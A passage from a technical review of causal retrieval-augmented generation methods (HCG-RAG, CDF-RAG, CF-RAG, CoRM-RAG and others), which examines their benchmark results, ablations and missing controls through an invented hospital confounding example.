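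The tie also depends on which model judges the answers. With Kimi-K2.5 as the judge, GraphRAG's local search scores 0.023 higher than the best HCG-RAG graph, a statistically significant lead. Saouda and colleagues suspect that Kimi-K2.5 scores answers based on community summaries too high, since HCG-RAG's scores barely change between judges. But GLM-4.7 might equally score those answers too low, and there is no way to tell which without grades from the neurologists.

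On EpilepsyQA's causal-chain questions, the large HCG-RAG graph scores 0.605 and GraphRAG's local search scores 0.588. On the counterfactual questions, where a causal model should be most useful, HCG-RAG scores 0.548 and GraphRAG scores 0.589. There are only 39 counterfactual questions, so this gap may be noise, but the results give no evidence that the graph's arrows help with the hardest causal questions.

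Saouda and colleagues also checked whether the advantage over FastGraphRAG is larger on questions that need several steps. It was 0.038 on those and 0.044 on "lookup-heavy" questions. But 102 of the 108 lookup-heavy questions are the mechanism questions, which they elsewhere count as needing several steps, so the comparison can't show much either way.

The strongest argument for HCG-RAG is efficiency. It matches GraphRAG on epilepsy, at least with GLM-4.7 as judge, while using between a twentieth and a seventh as many nodes. On the cancer guidelines, its prompts are about a third shorter than those of GraphRAG's local search.

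### Why novels are different

HCG-RAG does worse than ordinary RAG, which uses no graph, on the 2,010 questions about novels in GraphRAG-Bench. The small version, the only one tested, scores 0.524 and ordinary RAG scores 0.544, a small but statistically significant difference. LightRAG scores 0.579 and FastGraphRAG 0.596.

Saouda and colleagues say this is because novels mostly lack the hierarchical causal structure of medicine. In medicine the same kinds of cause recur, so a type such as treatment efficacy applies to hundreds of combinations of drug and disease. Novels are also full of causes and effects, but a particular one, such as a quarrel between two characters, usually happens once. A closed list of types therefore has few repeated cases to cover, and it may leave out the people and events that the questions are about. Naming an outcome in advance also makes less sense, since a story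 has no equivalent of "Patient Outcome".

HippoRAG2 shows the opposite pattern, with a larger gain over ordinary RAG on the novels than on the guidelines. It can link any phrase to any other, so it can follow a loosely organised story, while HCG-RAG needs a subject that fits its vocabulary. Even for general graphs, the benefit on fiction is uncertain. *Beyond Linear Context* (2026) reports that a small model scored about eight percentage points higher with a graph of a novel than when it read the text in order, but the difference was not significant after statistical correction.

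When given the full text instead of retrieved passages, gpt-5.4-mini scored 0.591 on the novels, well above HCG-RAG and close to FastGraphRAG. It did much worse than HCG-RAG on the medical and epilepsy questions.

### What the ablation shows

Saouda and colleagues ran two ablations on the small medical graph. In the first, the search worked as usual, but the answering model received the names of the variables and the arrows between them instead of the passages. In the second, they skipped the search and gave the model the whole corpus.

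| What the answering model receives | Correctness, all questions | Correctness, complex reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Passages chosen through the graph (normal HCG-RAG) | 0.668 | 0.655 |
| Five passages chosen by similarity (ordinary RAG) | 0.608 | 0.555 |
| The whole corpus | 0.505 | 0.449 |
| Variable names and arrows only | 0.480 | 0.506 |

Replacing the passages with the graph lowered the score by 0.188, which is unsurprising because a graph leaves out clinical details. For example, an arrow from a bladder cancer's stage to its treatment doesn't include the name of the operation, the drug that follows it or which patients should have neither. Saouda and colleagues conclude that the graph works as a filter for evidence, and that the model doesn't reason over the graph itself.

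The conclusion is right for HCG-RAG as built, because the normal system never shows the model the graph. The ablation doesn't settle whether a model could benefit from seeing it, which would take a version that supplies the passages and the arrows together. The arrows may have some value, because on complex reasoning they alone scored higher than the whole corpus. But that score may also reflect what gpt-5.4-mini learned about cancer in training, and the study has no score for the model given only the question.

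The low score for the whole corpus shows that selecting text matters on these questions, but a causal graph may not be needed to select it, since five chunks picked by similarity already recover about 0.10 of the loss.

The case for the causal graph therefore rests on the remaining 0.060, the difference between using HCG-RAG's passages and ordinary RAG's. In the abstract, Saouda and colleagues credit the causal graph with this gain. But HCG-RAG's prompts are also about 50% longer, at 11,430 tokens against 7,500. Ordinary RAG would need seven or eight chunks to match that length, and they did not test it with more than five.

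### The control that is missing

To show that causality contributed to the 0.060 gain, researchers would have to keep HCG-RAG's variables, passages and search but change the arrows. For example, the model could link two variables whenever a doctor reading about one would want to read about the other. If this typed, non-causal graph also scored 0.668, the vocabulary would explain the gain. A simpler control would skip the arrows and return the passages closest to the matched variables. Wang, Liang and colleagues ran part of such a test on CausalRAG2, replacing its causal gates with random ones, but HCG-RAG has no equivalent test.

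RAGU's graph of the same cancer guidelines has 29 fixed entity types and 49 relation types and isn't built around causes. It still isn't a clean control for HCG-RAG, because its types are general ones, such as person, organisation and date, and the whole system differs. On complex reasoning it scored 0.537 and HippoRAG2 scored 0.684, so a fixed vocabulary doesn't guarantee good answers.

The closest evidence comes from *AtomicRAG* (Hou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which was tested on the same guidelines and novels. Hou and colleagues argue that labelled relations are too error-prone to guide a search. In one of their examples, a graph records darker skin as a symptom of basal cell skin cancer, although the text only describes how the cancer looks on darker skin. AtomicRAG's links therefore have no labels and record only that two things are related and how strongly. The system also splits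 the documents into "atoms", short statements that each make sense alone, and retrieves those instead of chunks.

With GPT-4o-mini, AtomicRAG scored 0.732 on the cancer guidelines. It scored 0.720 without the graph search and 0.643 with ordinary chunks in place of atoms. When Hou and colleagues removed the graph search, question splitting and final filter together, plain similarity search still scored 0.695 over atoms, compared with 0.610 over chunks. On the novels, removing the graph search lowered the score by 0.016, and replacing atoms with chunks lowered it by 0.080.

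These scores aren't comparable with HCG-RAG's, because the models and the judge differ. But they suggest that HCG-RAG could gain from narrower search targets, even without causality. It matches a question against short descriptions of single variables and finds passages partly through one-line descriptions of mechanisms. Like atoms, these descriptions are much narrower than a 1,200-word chunk on several topics.

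### Arrows that nobody checked

The neurologists checked the questions and answers in EpilepsyQA, but no expert checked the arrows in any of the graphs. Saouda and colleagues say an audit was beyond the study's scope, but that the small graph makes one feasible. They also call their automated results a lower bound on what the method could achieve after expert correction. They haven't tested that claim, and the small difference between graphs with 978 and 17,104 arrows gives little reason to expect that correction would raise the scores much.

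The case studies suggest what an audit might find. In one, the question is which cancer is most likely in a 25-year-old with swollen lymph nodes in the upper body. HCG-RAG correctly answered Hodgkin lymphoma, while FastGraphRAG answered breast cancer. Another question is about p16, a protein that doctors use as a marker for throat cancers caused by the human papillomavirus (HPV). HCG-RAG explained the link to HPV, while FastGraphRAG called p16 a biomarker test without mentioning it.

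Saouda and colleagues say the search succeeded by following causal pathways such as "biomarker → subtype". In biology, the causation runs the other way. The virus causes the cancer and makes its cells produce more p16, so lowering p16 in a sample would not change the tumour's subtype. The arrow represents what a doctor can infer from the test. The search still found the right passage, probably because a link between the marker and the virus is useful in either direction.

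These examples come from 32 questions on which HCG-RAG beat FastGraphRAG by more than 0.3. The paper doesn't report how many questions had the opposite result, although FastGraphRAG had the higher average.

HCG-RAG can tolerate many wrong causal links because the answering model receives only passages. A wrong link may still lead to a relevant passage, and the model can then use what the passage says. This makes the system more robust than CausalRAG, whose final answer depends on a summary of the graph. It also means that high scores are no evidence that the links are correct, so a doctor who consulted the graph to learn what causes what could be misled.

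## Checking and steering answers with causal chains

HCG-RAG uses its causal links only to find passages. Other systems write causal chains into the prompt, or test a draft answer against the causal graph and have the model revise it.

### Testing the drug answer against a graph

Suppose a model is given only the overall death rates from the invented hospital and drafts the answer "The drug raises deaths". The causal graph has two links, severity → treatment and severity → death.

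The graph has no arrow from the drug to death, so it doesn't support the draft's claim. Deleting the claim would leave the question unanswered, but the graph also shows the draft's mistake. Arrows traced backwards from treatment and death both lead to severity, which marks it as a confounder. The system can then search for death rates by severity and have the model write a new draft that explains why the overall rates mislead.

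This check depends on tracing both ends of a claim back to a common cause. CDF-RAG, CC-RAG, CIP and Causal-Counterfactual RAG all use causal links to improve answers, but none of them includes this step.

### How CDF-RAG checks a draft

*CDF-RAG* (Khatibi, Wang and Rahmani, 2025) combines a causal graph with repeated checking and rewriting. To build the graph, a small classifier picks out cause-effect pairs from text, and GPT-4 accepts, rejects, reverses or rewords each one. The prompt tells GPT-4 to rely on its "internal knowledge and reasoning" and doesn't include the sentence the pair came from. GPT-4 therefore checks each pair against what it learned in training, and it may reject a new or surprising finding that the document reports correctly.

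When a question arrives, another model expands it, simplifies it or splits it into parts. Khatibi and colleagues trained this model with reinforcement learning, using the following reward:

R = λ₁ × relevance + λ₂ × causal depth + λ₃ × similarity to the original question + λ₄ × (1 − hallucination rate)

The λs are adjustable weights. Causal depth counts the links in the retrieved chains, so the model receives a higher reward for finding long chains even when a short one would answer the question.

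In the paper's example, the question is "Why do people get sick from poor living conditions?" The system splits it into questions about housing, sanitation and overcrowding. It then retrieves passages by similarity, along with chains from the graph such as poor housing → mould exposure → asthma. The model drafts an answer from both, and the system calculates two scores:

causal consistency = retrieved links that the draft expresses ÷ all retrieved links

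hallucination = 1 − (draft claims that the retrieved material supports ÷ all draft claims)

If causal consistency is too low, the model writes a new answer under stricter instructions. If the hallucination score is too high, the system rewrites the answer to fit the evidence. The paper doesn't give either threshold.

The drug example shows a flaw in the causal score. Suppose the system has retrieved the links severity → treatment and severity → death.

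| Draft | Causal consistency | Is the draft right? |
|---|---|---|
| The drug raises deaths. | 0 of 2 | No |
| The drug lowers deaths. | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| Doctors give the drug mainly to severe cases, severe cases die more often, and the drug raises deaths. | 2 of 2 | No |

The score measures how much of the retrieved graph a draft repeats. A false claim doesn't lower the score if the draft also repeats the links, and a correct short answer triggers a rewrite. The hallucination score could still flag the third draft, because the graph doesn't support one of its three claims. But the system also retrieves passages, and a model that misreads the overall death rates as evidence of harm would count all three claims as supported.

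In the example about living conditions, the verifying model found no hallucinations in the draft. The system then reworded the draft into the final answer and added that poor housing leads to inadequate ventilation, a claim that appears in none of the chains or passages shown.

### CDF-RAG's results

Khatibi and colleagues used about 2,200 questions from four datasets. CosmosQA is about everyday situations, MedQA and MedMCQA contain medical exam questions, and AdversarialQA contains reading comprehension questions that people wrote to make a model answer incorrectly. The table gives accuracy in percent with GPT-4 as the answering model.

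| System | AdversarialQA | CosmosQA | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDF-RAG | 89 | 89 | 92 | 94 |
| Gym-RAG | 78 | 82 | 83 | 78 |
| RQ-RAG | 76 | 80 | 82 | 76 |
| Smart-RAG | 74 | 78 | 81 | 74 |
| CausalRAG | 71 | 76 | 79 | 72 |
| Causal-First Graph RAG | 68 | 73 | 76 | 68 |

CDF-RAG leads by 7 to 16 points, but the two baselines with causal structure, CausalRAG and Causal-First Graph RAG, come last on every dataset. They rank below Gym-RAG, RQ-RAG and Smart-RAG, which have no causal graph and instead improve the search or the question. If causal links were the main source of CDF-RAG's lead, the other causal systems should do better. Khatibi and colleagues attribute Causal-First Graph RAG's low scores to a lack of causal reasoning, although they introduce it as a system that prioritises cause-effect relationships.

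The accuracy results don't include ordinary RAG or GPT-4 without retrieval. GPT-4 learned a lot of medicine in training, so some of the 94% accuracy on MedMCQA probably comes from memory. Khatibi and colleagues also extracted the causal graph from the same four datasets, and the paper doesn't describe excluding the test questions. If they were included, the graph could contain some of the answers.

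Khatibi and colleagues define causal retrieval coverage as the share of retrieved items that belong to a verified causal path for the question. Despite its name, this metric is closer to precision than to recall, since it doesn't count links that the search missed. With GPT-4, CDF-RAG scored 0.89 on AdversarialQA, 0.91 on CosmosQA and 1.00 on MedMCQA, compared with 0.72, 0.74 and 0.85 for CausalRAG. But GPT-4 verified the links in both the answer key and CDF-RAG's own graph, which gives CDF-RAG an advantage over systems that search elsewhere.

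The hallucination rate has a similar problem. It was 4% to 7% for CDF-RAG and 11% to 14% for Gym-RAG, again with GPT-4. A model decides which answers count as hallucinated, and CDF-RAG uses the same kind of check to correct its answers before they are scored.

The ablation started with ordinary RAG and added one part at a time.

| Version | F1 | Hallucination rate | Links per retrieved chain |
|---|---|---|---|
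| Ordinary RAG | 0.68 | 18% | 1.50 |
| Plus question rewriting | 0.74 | 14% | 1.70 |
| Plus causal graph | 0.78 | 12% | 1.92 |
| Plus rewriting of retrieved knowledge | 0.82 | 8% | 2.00 |
| Plus hallucination correction | 0.86 | 7% | 2.02 |

The causal graph accounts for 0.04 of the total gain of 0.18. The causal consistency check has no row of its own, so its contribution is unknown. The last column is hard to explain because the chains come from the causal graph, which the first two versions don't search.

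### CC-RAG and its revision

In *CC-RAG*, Parekh, Jiang and Han (2025) steer the answer with a causal chain chosen in advance. They collect documents on one theme, and GPT-4o extracts triples of cause, relation and effect, including causes that the text only implies. For each question, a model decides whether the user wants causes or effects, and the system follows the causal links backward for causes or forward for effects. The model then picks the chain that best answers the question and writes an answer with a justification. This keeps the search going in the right direction, but no step checks the finished answer.

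Parekh and colleagues tested CC-RAG on 20 documents about Bitcoin prices and 20 about Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder. Human reviewers preferred its answers on 10 of 18 Bitcoin questions, against 5 for ordinary RAG, and on 13 of 25 Gaucher questions, against 6. One Bitcoin question was how Andrew Yang's support for blockchain technology influenced Bitcoin's adoption. Ordinary RAG answered that its passages didn't mention Yang. CC-RAG answered that Yang had helped legitimise the technology, which "likely contributed to broader acceptance". Parekh and colleagues count this as a plausible inference, but warn that the system can generalise from weak evidence. The documents may mention Yang somewhere, but the answer cites no evidence that his support affected adoption.

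*Structure-Augmented Reasoning Generation* (Parekh et al., 2025) describes the revised system, SARG, which builds its graph from the passages retrieved for a question and gives the model both the chains and the source text. In the tests, every system received the gold documents, so the scores measure reasoning, not search. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, SARG beat ordinary RAG on F1 by 2 to 20 points in five of six comparisons using small open models.

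SARG also has better controls than the other systems that check or steer answers. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers, and the table shows the percentage whose conclusions GPT-4o judged to match the reference.

| Version | Bitcoin (20 questions) | Gaucher disease (25 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| SARG | 65.0 | 73.6 |
| Same content as flat text, without chains | 52.9 | 61.6 |
| Generic triples instead of SARG's | 48.0 | 39.4 |
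| Ordinary RAG | 42.4 | 74.0 |

Writing the content as chains instead of flat text added 12 points on both test sets. This is the most direct evidence that arrows in the prompt can help a model use its evidence. But the test sets are tiny, and the scores are unstable. Keeping five candidate chains at each step of the search instead of three lowered the Bitcoin score from 65.0 to 47.5, a larger change than removing the chains. On Gaucher disease, ordinary RAG also beat SARG with all three small models, by 10.5 points with a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, although questions about disease mechanisms should suit causal chains.

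The comparison with generic triples doesn't isolate the effect of causality either. Generic extraction produced two to three times as many nodes, which adds clutter. SARG's triples are not all causal, because its extraction prompt also covers which counties share a border, where people work and when they were born. Elsewhere, the paper gives birthplace as an example of the static facts SARG is designed to leave out.

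One case that Parekh and colleagues present as a success shows why missing steps need checking. The source is an abstract about a fast-developing form of type 1 diabetes that can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication. The question is how susceptibility genes affect the timely treatment of ketoacidosis. Using a graph drawn by human annotators, a model answered that the evidence was insufficient. SARG instead built the chain genes → diabetes → early diagnosis → timely treatment. The abstract states that early diagnosis is critical for timely treatment, but not that having the disease leads to early diagnosis. The genes make a diagnosis necessary but don't make it early, so the human graph's answer is more causally coherent.

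### CIP: a causal structure in the prompt

In *CIP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model reads the documents and extracts a "causal structure", which goes into the prompt before the full text. The structure can also include attributes and non-causal facts, such as Leonardo DiCaprio's starring role in *Titanic*. CIP does not check the answer before the user sees it.

This paper uses its causal consistency score only to grade answers, and the score is unrelated to CDF-RAG's. An algorithm turns an answer's causal claims into a graph and looks for loops, such as A causes B and B causes A. An answer scores 1 if it has no loops and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't compare the claims with the evidence, so "The drug raises deaths" scores 1 whatever the evidence shows. An answer that correctly describes a feedback loop scores 0, whereas *CogniRAG* treats feedback loops as a kind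 of causal link worth storing.

GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.40 with CIP. If the score were measured as defined, 95% of GPT-4o's answers without CIP would have contained a causal loop. That is hard to believe, so the measurement probably differs from the definition.

Ma and colleagues also counted the claims in each answer that they could trace to a graph of the source documents. The average rose from 0.35 to 2.96 per answer. They call this average the "attributable rate" when comparing it with other methods, but it is a count, so longer answers tend to score higher. Some of the gain may come from longer answers, because the baseline prompt asks the model to answer "concisely and accurately" and the CIP prompt doesn't.

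The paper includes a proof that CIP can't increase the risk of hallucination. The proof assumes that the extracted structure keeps every fact needed for the answer and contains nothing that depends on irrelevant material. The proof doesn't show that CIP's extractor meets these conditions. It also compares a model that sees only the structure with one that sees only the documents, but CIP's prompt contains both.

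### What-if questions as a test

*Causal-Counterfactual RAG* (Khadilkar and Gupta, 2025) tests whether each cause was necessary for the outcome. (CF-RAG, a different system, uses counterfactual questions during retrieval.) Google's Gemini 1.5 extracts cause-effect pairs and builds the graph. For each question, the system finds matching events by embedding similarity. Because embeddings place opposites close together, Gemini then confirms that the events go in the same direction, so that "sales increased" doesn't match "sales decreased".

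The system then retrieves the causes of the outcome. For each cause, Gemini writes the logical opposite, and the system looks for matching events in the graph and follows their effects. If the outcome disappears, the system concludes that the cause was necessary. Gemini then writes the final answer, with instructions to prioritize these simulations.

In the hospital, the opposite of "patients received the drug" is "patients did not receive the drug". If the graph includes the overall rates, following this event leads to the lower death rate, and the system concludes that the drug was necessary for the extra deaths. This conclusion rests on the same association as the original error, even though it looks like a counterfactual. The graph might also have no event for the opposite. The paper doesn't explain how the system handles this, and a model could easily mistake missing information for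 a missing effect.

Khadilkar and Gupta compared the system only with ordinary RAG, on questions that language models wrote from academic papers and a custom dataset. They don't report the number of questions.

| Measure | Ordinary RAG | Causal-Counterfactual RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60.13 | 80.57 |
| Recall | 74.58 | 78.18 |
| Causal chain integrity | 53.62 | 75.58 |
| Counterfactual robustness | 49.12 | 69.90 |

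Causal chain integrity is a weighted sum of the embedding similarity between the answer and a reference answer, and a small LLM judge's marks for correctness and for faithfulness and reasoning. Counterfactual robustness grades what-if reasoning with the same kind of mixture, so neither causal measure examines a chain.

### Extra model calls

All of these systems use more model calls than the ordinary RAG they are compared with. The extra calls could help even without causal structure, for example by catching an earlier mistake.

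| System | What it checks | Who or what checks it | Did a non-causal baseline get as many calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDF-RAG | Whether the draft repeats the retrieved links, and whether the evidence supports its claims | A GPT-based verifier for support | No evidence that it did; the paper reports no call counts |
| CC-RAG and SARG | Whether the search should look for causes or effects | A language model in CC-RAG, a small trained classifier in SARG | Only in SARG's test with flat text, which used the same extracted content |
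| CIP | Loops in the answer's causal claims, for grading only | An algorithm | No, the baselines lack the extraction step |
| Causal-Counterfactual RAG | Direction of matched events, and whether a cause was necessary | Gemini 1.5 | No |

A fair control for CDF-RAG would be ordinary RAG with the same number of extra model calls, used to check the draft against the passages and correct it. In a control for Causal-Counterfactual RAG, a model could apply the same what-if questions to the passages without a graph.

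### When the graph is wrong

All these methods depend on correct links. Suppose the extraction model adds the link drug → more deaths from a statement that treated patients died more often. The draft "The drug raises deaths" now matches the graph, so CDF-RAG's causal check would be more likely to accept it than the correct answer, which contradicts a retrieved link and could trigger a rewrite. CC-RAG could pick the false link as its chain, and CIP could put it in the prompt. The what-if test would also confirm the link, as it does with the overall death rates.

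CDF-RAG checks each link against GPT-4's knowledge, which may include the fact that a common drug saves lives, so the check could help here. It would be less useful for a new drug.

Models tend to infer causal links that don't exist. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026) measures this with the causal hallucination rate, which is a model's accuracy on causally linked pairs of events minus its accuracy on unlinked pairs. A positive rate means the model finds too many causes. For example, a hypothetical model that is right about 90% of linked pairs and 50% of unlinked pairs has a rate of 0.4. Given 10 linked pairs and 40 unlinked ones, it would add 9 true links and 20 false ones to the graph, and many false claims would then pass a check against that graph.

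A safer check would go back to the passage behind each link. Causal-Counterfactual RAG makes this possible by storing a reference to the source text with every link. In the hospital example, the passage would show that the link rests on a comparison of overall death rates. The checking model would still have to recognise that such a comparison doesn't establish a cause.

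## Causal reasoning about the retrieval step itself

CDF-RAG, HCG-RAG and the other causal systems look for causes and effects described in documents, such as severity leading to treatment. Several papers from 2026 instead apply causal ideas to the search, to find which passage makes the answer correct. Liu, Qi and colleagues distinguish causality in the content of the documents from causality in the retrieval process. A system that models only the retrieval process needs no graph of the documents, so it avoids false links from extraction. But it has no information about what causes what in the world, which limits its use for causal questions.

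### The correlation trap

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, introduces a system called CF-RAG. It addresses the "Correlation Trap", in which misleading passages that are strongly related to the question outweigh the few that determine the answer. A detailed summary of the method on the website Paper Notes gives an example. A user asks who the lead actor in *The Dark Knight* is, and the search returns many reviews praising Heath Ledger's performance as the Joker. The lead is Christian Bale, but a model given mostly passages about Ledger may name Ledger.

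CF-RAG tests each passage against counterfactual queries, which are similar questions with different answers. If a user asks who played the lead in a film, a review of Heath Ledger's Joker is poor evidence, because it matches "Who played the main villain?" at least as well.

These queries are not counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. They also differ from the what-if questions Khadilkar and Gupta use, which are about events in the documents.

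### One query, step by step

CF-RAG generates three variants of the question by changing a role, a date, an entity or the scope. Each variant must stay close in meaning to the original but have a different answer. The system then searches with the original question and all the variants, pools the results, and removes duplicates and weak passages. Searching for the villain deliberately retrieves more passages about Ledger, so that the system can recognise them as being about the villain.

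Next, it sorts the passages into four groups by topic and draws three samples from them. The language model writes a separate draft answer from each sample. This is the arbitration step, and it keeps the pile of Ledger reviews from drowning out a single article about Bale in every draft. The system scores each draft as follows:

causal score = average, over the draft's passages, of (match with the question − best match with any variant)

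total = 0.6 × consistency + 0.4 × causal score

Consistency measures whether the draft agrees with its own passages. The matches are relevance scores from a reranker. The numbers in this table are invented, and each draft has one passage.

| Draft answer | Passage | Match with the question | Best match with a variant | Causal score | Consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heath Ledger | Review of the Joker | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
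| Christian Bale | Article on Bale's leading role | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

On consistency alone, or on the match with the question alone, Ledger would win. The causal score reverses the result.

If the drafts broadly agree, CF-RAG returns the one with the highest total. If they conflict, it combines the top three. By default there are only three drafts, so in a serious conflict it combines all of them, including the Ledger draft.

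The summary's other sample variant is "Who is the lead actor in *Batman Begins*?", but Bale leads that film too, so the variant breaks the rule that the answers must differ. A passage about Bale playing Batman in both films would match both questions equally well and score about zero, although it contains the right answer. The example may come from the summary and not the paper, but the rule is hard to enforce either way, because a system can't confirm that two questions have different answers without already having the answer to the original question.

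### CF-RAG's results

The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. PopQA asks about obscure entities, and PubHealth contains health claims to check. Self-RAG is a model trained to assess the passages it retrieves, and Speculative-RAG also writes several drafts in parallel.

| System and language model | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | PopQA | MuSiQue | PubHealth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
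| Ordinary RAG, Llama 3 8B | 36.0 | 31.1 | 42.5 | 21.4 | 48.6 | 35.9 |
| Self-RAG, Llama 2 7B | 28.5 | 64.4 | 54.0 | 20.6 | 73.2 | 48.1 |
| Speculative-RAG, Mistral 7B | 49.0 | 74.2 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 76.6 | 57.8 |
| CF-RAG, Llama 2 7B | 79.3 | 76.2 | 67.2 | 48.8 | 78.2 | 69.9 |
| CF-RAG, Llama 3 8B | 88.6 | 81.0 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 83.4 | 76.2 |

The HotpotQA score is surprisingly high for a model of this size. LogicRAG got only 62.6% with the stronger GPT-4o-mini and an LLM judge, which is more lenient than exact matching. The setups differ, for example in how many documents the system had to search, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

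The ablation suggests that much of the gain comes from something other than the causal parts.

| Version | HotpotQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full CF-RAG | 88.6 | 73.6 |
| Without counterfactual queries | 78.5 | 69.0 |
| Without dividing the evidence into groups | 84.3 | 67.3 |
| Without the causal score | 73.2 | 63.5 |

Removing the causal score lowers performance the most, by 15 points on HotpotQA and 10 on PopQA, so the comparison with nearby questions seems to help. But even without the causal score, the system beats Speculative-RAG by 24 points on HotpotQA. Drafting from several samples probably doesn't explain that lead, since Speculative-RAG does something similar. The lead may come from the reranker or from the documents each system searched.

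*RaCoT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea, generating a contrasting example for each question, but its gains were much smaller than CF-RAG's. It beat strong baselines, including Self-RAG, by 0.9 to 2.4 points on six benchmarks, among them PopQA and a version of TriviaQA. CF-RAG beat its best baseline by 18 points on average.

The strongest evidence for CF-RAG comes from a test suited to its purpose, with 16 distractors that closely resembled the question. Ordinary RAG answered 8.6% of the questions correctly and CF-RAG answered 60.6%. In an error analysis, the share of errors due to spurious correlation fell from 56.7% to 13.3%. These percentages equal 17 and 4 out of 30, so the sample may have been only 30. CF-RAG took 2.9 seconds per question on average, about 1.4 times as long as ordinary RAG.

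### Why the score can reject a confounder

For causal questions, CF-RAG's test can penalise a passage the answer needs, because it counts a passage that fits another question better as a distraction. In the invented hospital, the user asks whether the drug lowers deaths, and the passage that prevents the mistake explains that doctors give the drug mainly to severe cases. That passage is a better answer to "Which patients get the drug?" If CF-RAG generated this question as a variant, the passage might match it at 0.9 and the original question at 0.4, for a causal score of −0.5. The passage with the overall death rates might match the original at 0.8 and the closest variant at 0.5, for a score of +0.3. The system would then favour a draft based on the misleading rates.

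This is likely to be a general problem, because a confounder is a separate topic with its own questions. CF-RAG is better suited to causal questions whose distractors are about the wrong drug, outcome or group of patients, because a variant that names the wrong drug or outcome would expose the passage as a distractor. Small models mostly lacked the skill of spotting such mismatches in *Same Evidence, Different Target*.

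### CoRM-RAG: evidence that survives a misleading question

The problem can also start with a user's false belief. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes that shark cartilage cures cancer and asks how it stops tumours. Similarity search retrieves pages on cartilage and tumours, which may include pseudoscience, and the model tends to agree with the user's premise.

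Their system, CoRM-RAG, ranks a document by whether it keeps the model right when the question is misleading. For a document d and a question x, the quantity they want to estimate is:

U(d, x) = the share of distorted versions of x that the model answers correctly when given d

To create training data, the researchers took about 10,000 questions from Natural Questions and had Qwen3-32B write five distorted versions of each, of three types:

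- **False premise.** "In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting?"
- **Confirmation bias.** "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?"
- **Distraction.** The question comes with an unrelated sentence, such as one about the eyes of the mantis shrimp.

Each distorted question keeps its original answer. The researchers searched with the plain question, which tends to find good evidence, and with the distorted ones, which retrieve misleading documents. Another model, Qwen3-14B, then answered every distorted version using one document at a time. A document that led to the right answer in four of the five versions scored 0.8.

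Running this test for every question would be too slow, so the researchers trained a small model, the evidence critic, to predict the score from the question and the document. In training, the critic compared one useful document with ten that had failed every time. When a user asks a question, the search finds 100 documents and the critic scores them. Only documents that score above a threshold reach the answering model, and if none do, the system refuses to answer.

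The table gives accuracy in percent without refusals, with Qwen3-8B writing the answers and GPT-5 judging them.

| How the system ranks documents | Natural Questions, plain | Natural Questions, distorted | TruthfulQA | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 45.8 | 39.5 | 34.9 | 25 ms |
| Standard reranker | 46.1 | 40.9 | 35.5 | 210 ms |
| Reranker trained on the distorted questions | 54.3 | 48.0 | 45.8 | 210 ms |
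| GPT-4o as reranker | 54.5 | 51.0 | 46.5 | about 20 s |
| CoRM-RAG | 53.9 | 52.6 | 47.0 | 215 ms |

The reranker in the third row is a useful control because it learned from the same distorted questions but judged each document separately as good or bad. On distorted questions, it gains 7.1 points over the standard reranker, compared with 11.7 for CoRM-RAG. It gains 8.2 points on plain questions, so part of the benefit probably comes from practice on this kind of question and has little to do with bias. The remaining 4.6 points of CoRM-RAG's gain come from how its critic learns, and they appear only when the question is distorted.

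Training on each kind of distortion improves accuracy on that kind. When the researchers left false premises out of the training, accuracy on questions with false premises fell from 50.2% to 45.4%. Leaving out confirmation bias lowered accuracy on that type from 53.5% to 45.2%.

GPT-4o wrote the test distortions, so their wording was new to the critic, but they followed the same three recipes as the training distortions. TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, is more independent, and CoRM-RAG leads the retrained reranker on it by 1.2 points and GPT-4o by 0.5. The shark cartilage question also falls outside the training recipes. Every training question keeps its original answer once the reader ignores the distortion, but this question depends on a false premise, so the right reply is that cartilage doesn't stop tumours. That limits how much the critic can help people who ask how one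 thing causes another when it doesn't.

When CoRM-RAG refuses the fifth of the distorted questions with the lowest scores, its accuracy on the rest rises from 52.6% to 62.0%. When it refuses half, accuracy rises to 78.0%. Out of 100 questions, refusing half gives 39 right answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with about 53 right and 47 wrong without refusals. Refusing questions based on the standard reranker's scores barely improved accuracy. The critic refuses when no single document looks strong enough, but it wasn't trained to detect when strong documents leave a causal question unanswered, such as whether a particular patient would have lived without the drug.

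### Whether distorting a question is an intervention

Liu, Yan and colleagues write that their method "can be viewed as an approximation of the do-operator", Pearl's notation for setting a variable instead of observing it. They say that if the answer stays the same however the question is distorted, the document is a "valid causal parent" of the correct decision and not a confounder.

The researchers carry out a real intervention. They choose the wording of the question, hold the document fixed and record the model's answer. Repeating this with different wordings shows how the wording affects the answer, and no hidden common cause can distort the result, because the researchers set the wording themselves.

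A correct answer doesn't show that the retrieved document caused it. To measure the document's effect, the researchers would have to vary the document, for example by comparing the model's answers with and without it, but their scoring has no run without a document. If Qwen3-14B remembers who painted the Mona Lisa, a useless page can earn a high score because the model would have been right anyway. The training partly compensates by contrasting successful documents with ones that failed every time, but it can still reward a page for an answer the model remembered.

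The term "causal parent" also blurs the difference between the answer a model writes and the fact it describes. A document can cause a model to write "Leonardo da Vinci", but it has no effect on who painted the picture. Likewise, the researchers in the drug example set the wording of a question, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when doctors give the drug to someone who would not otherwise get it.

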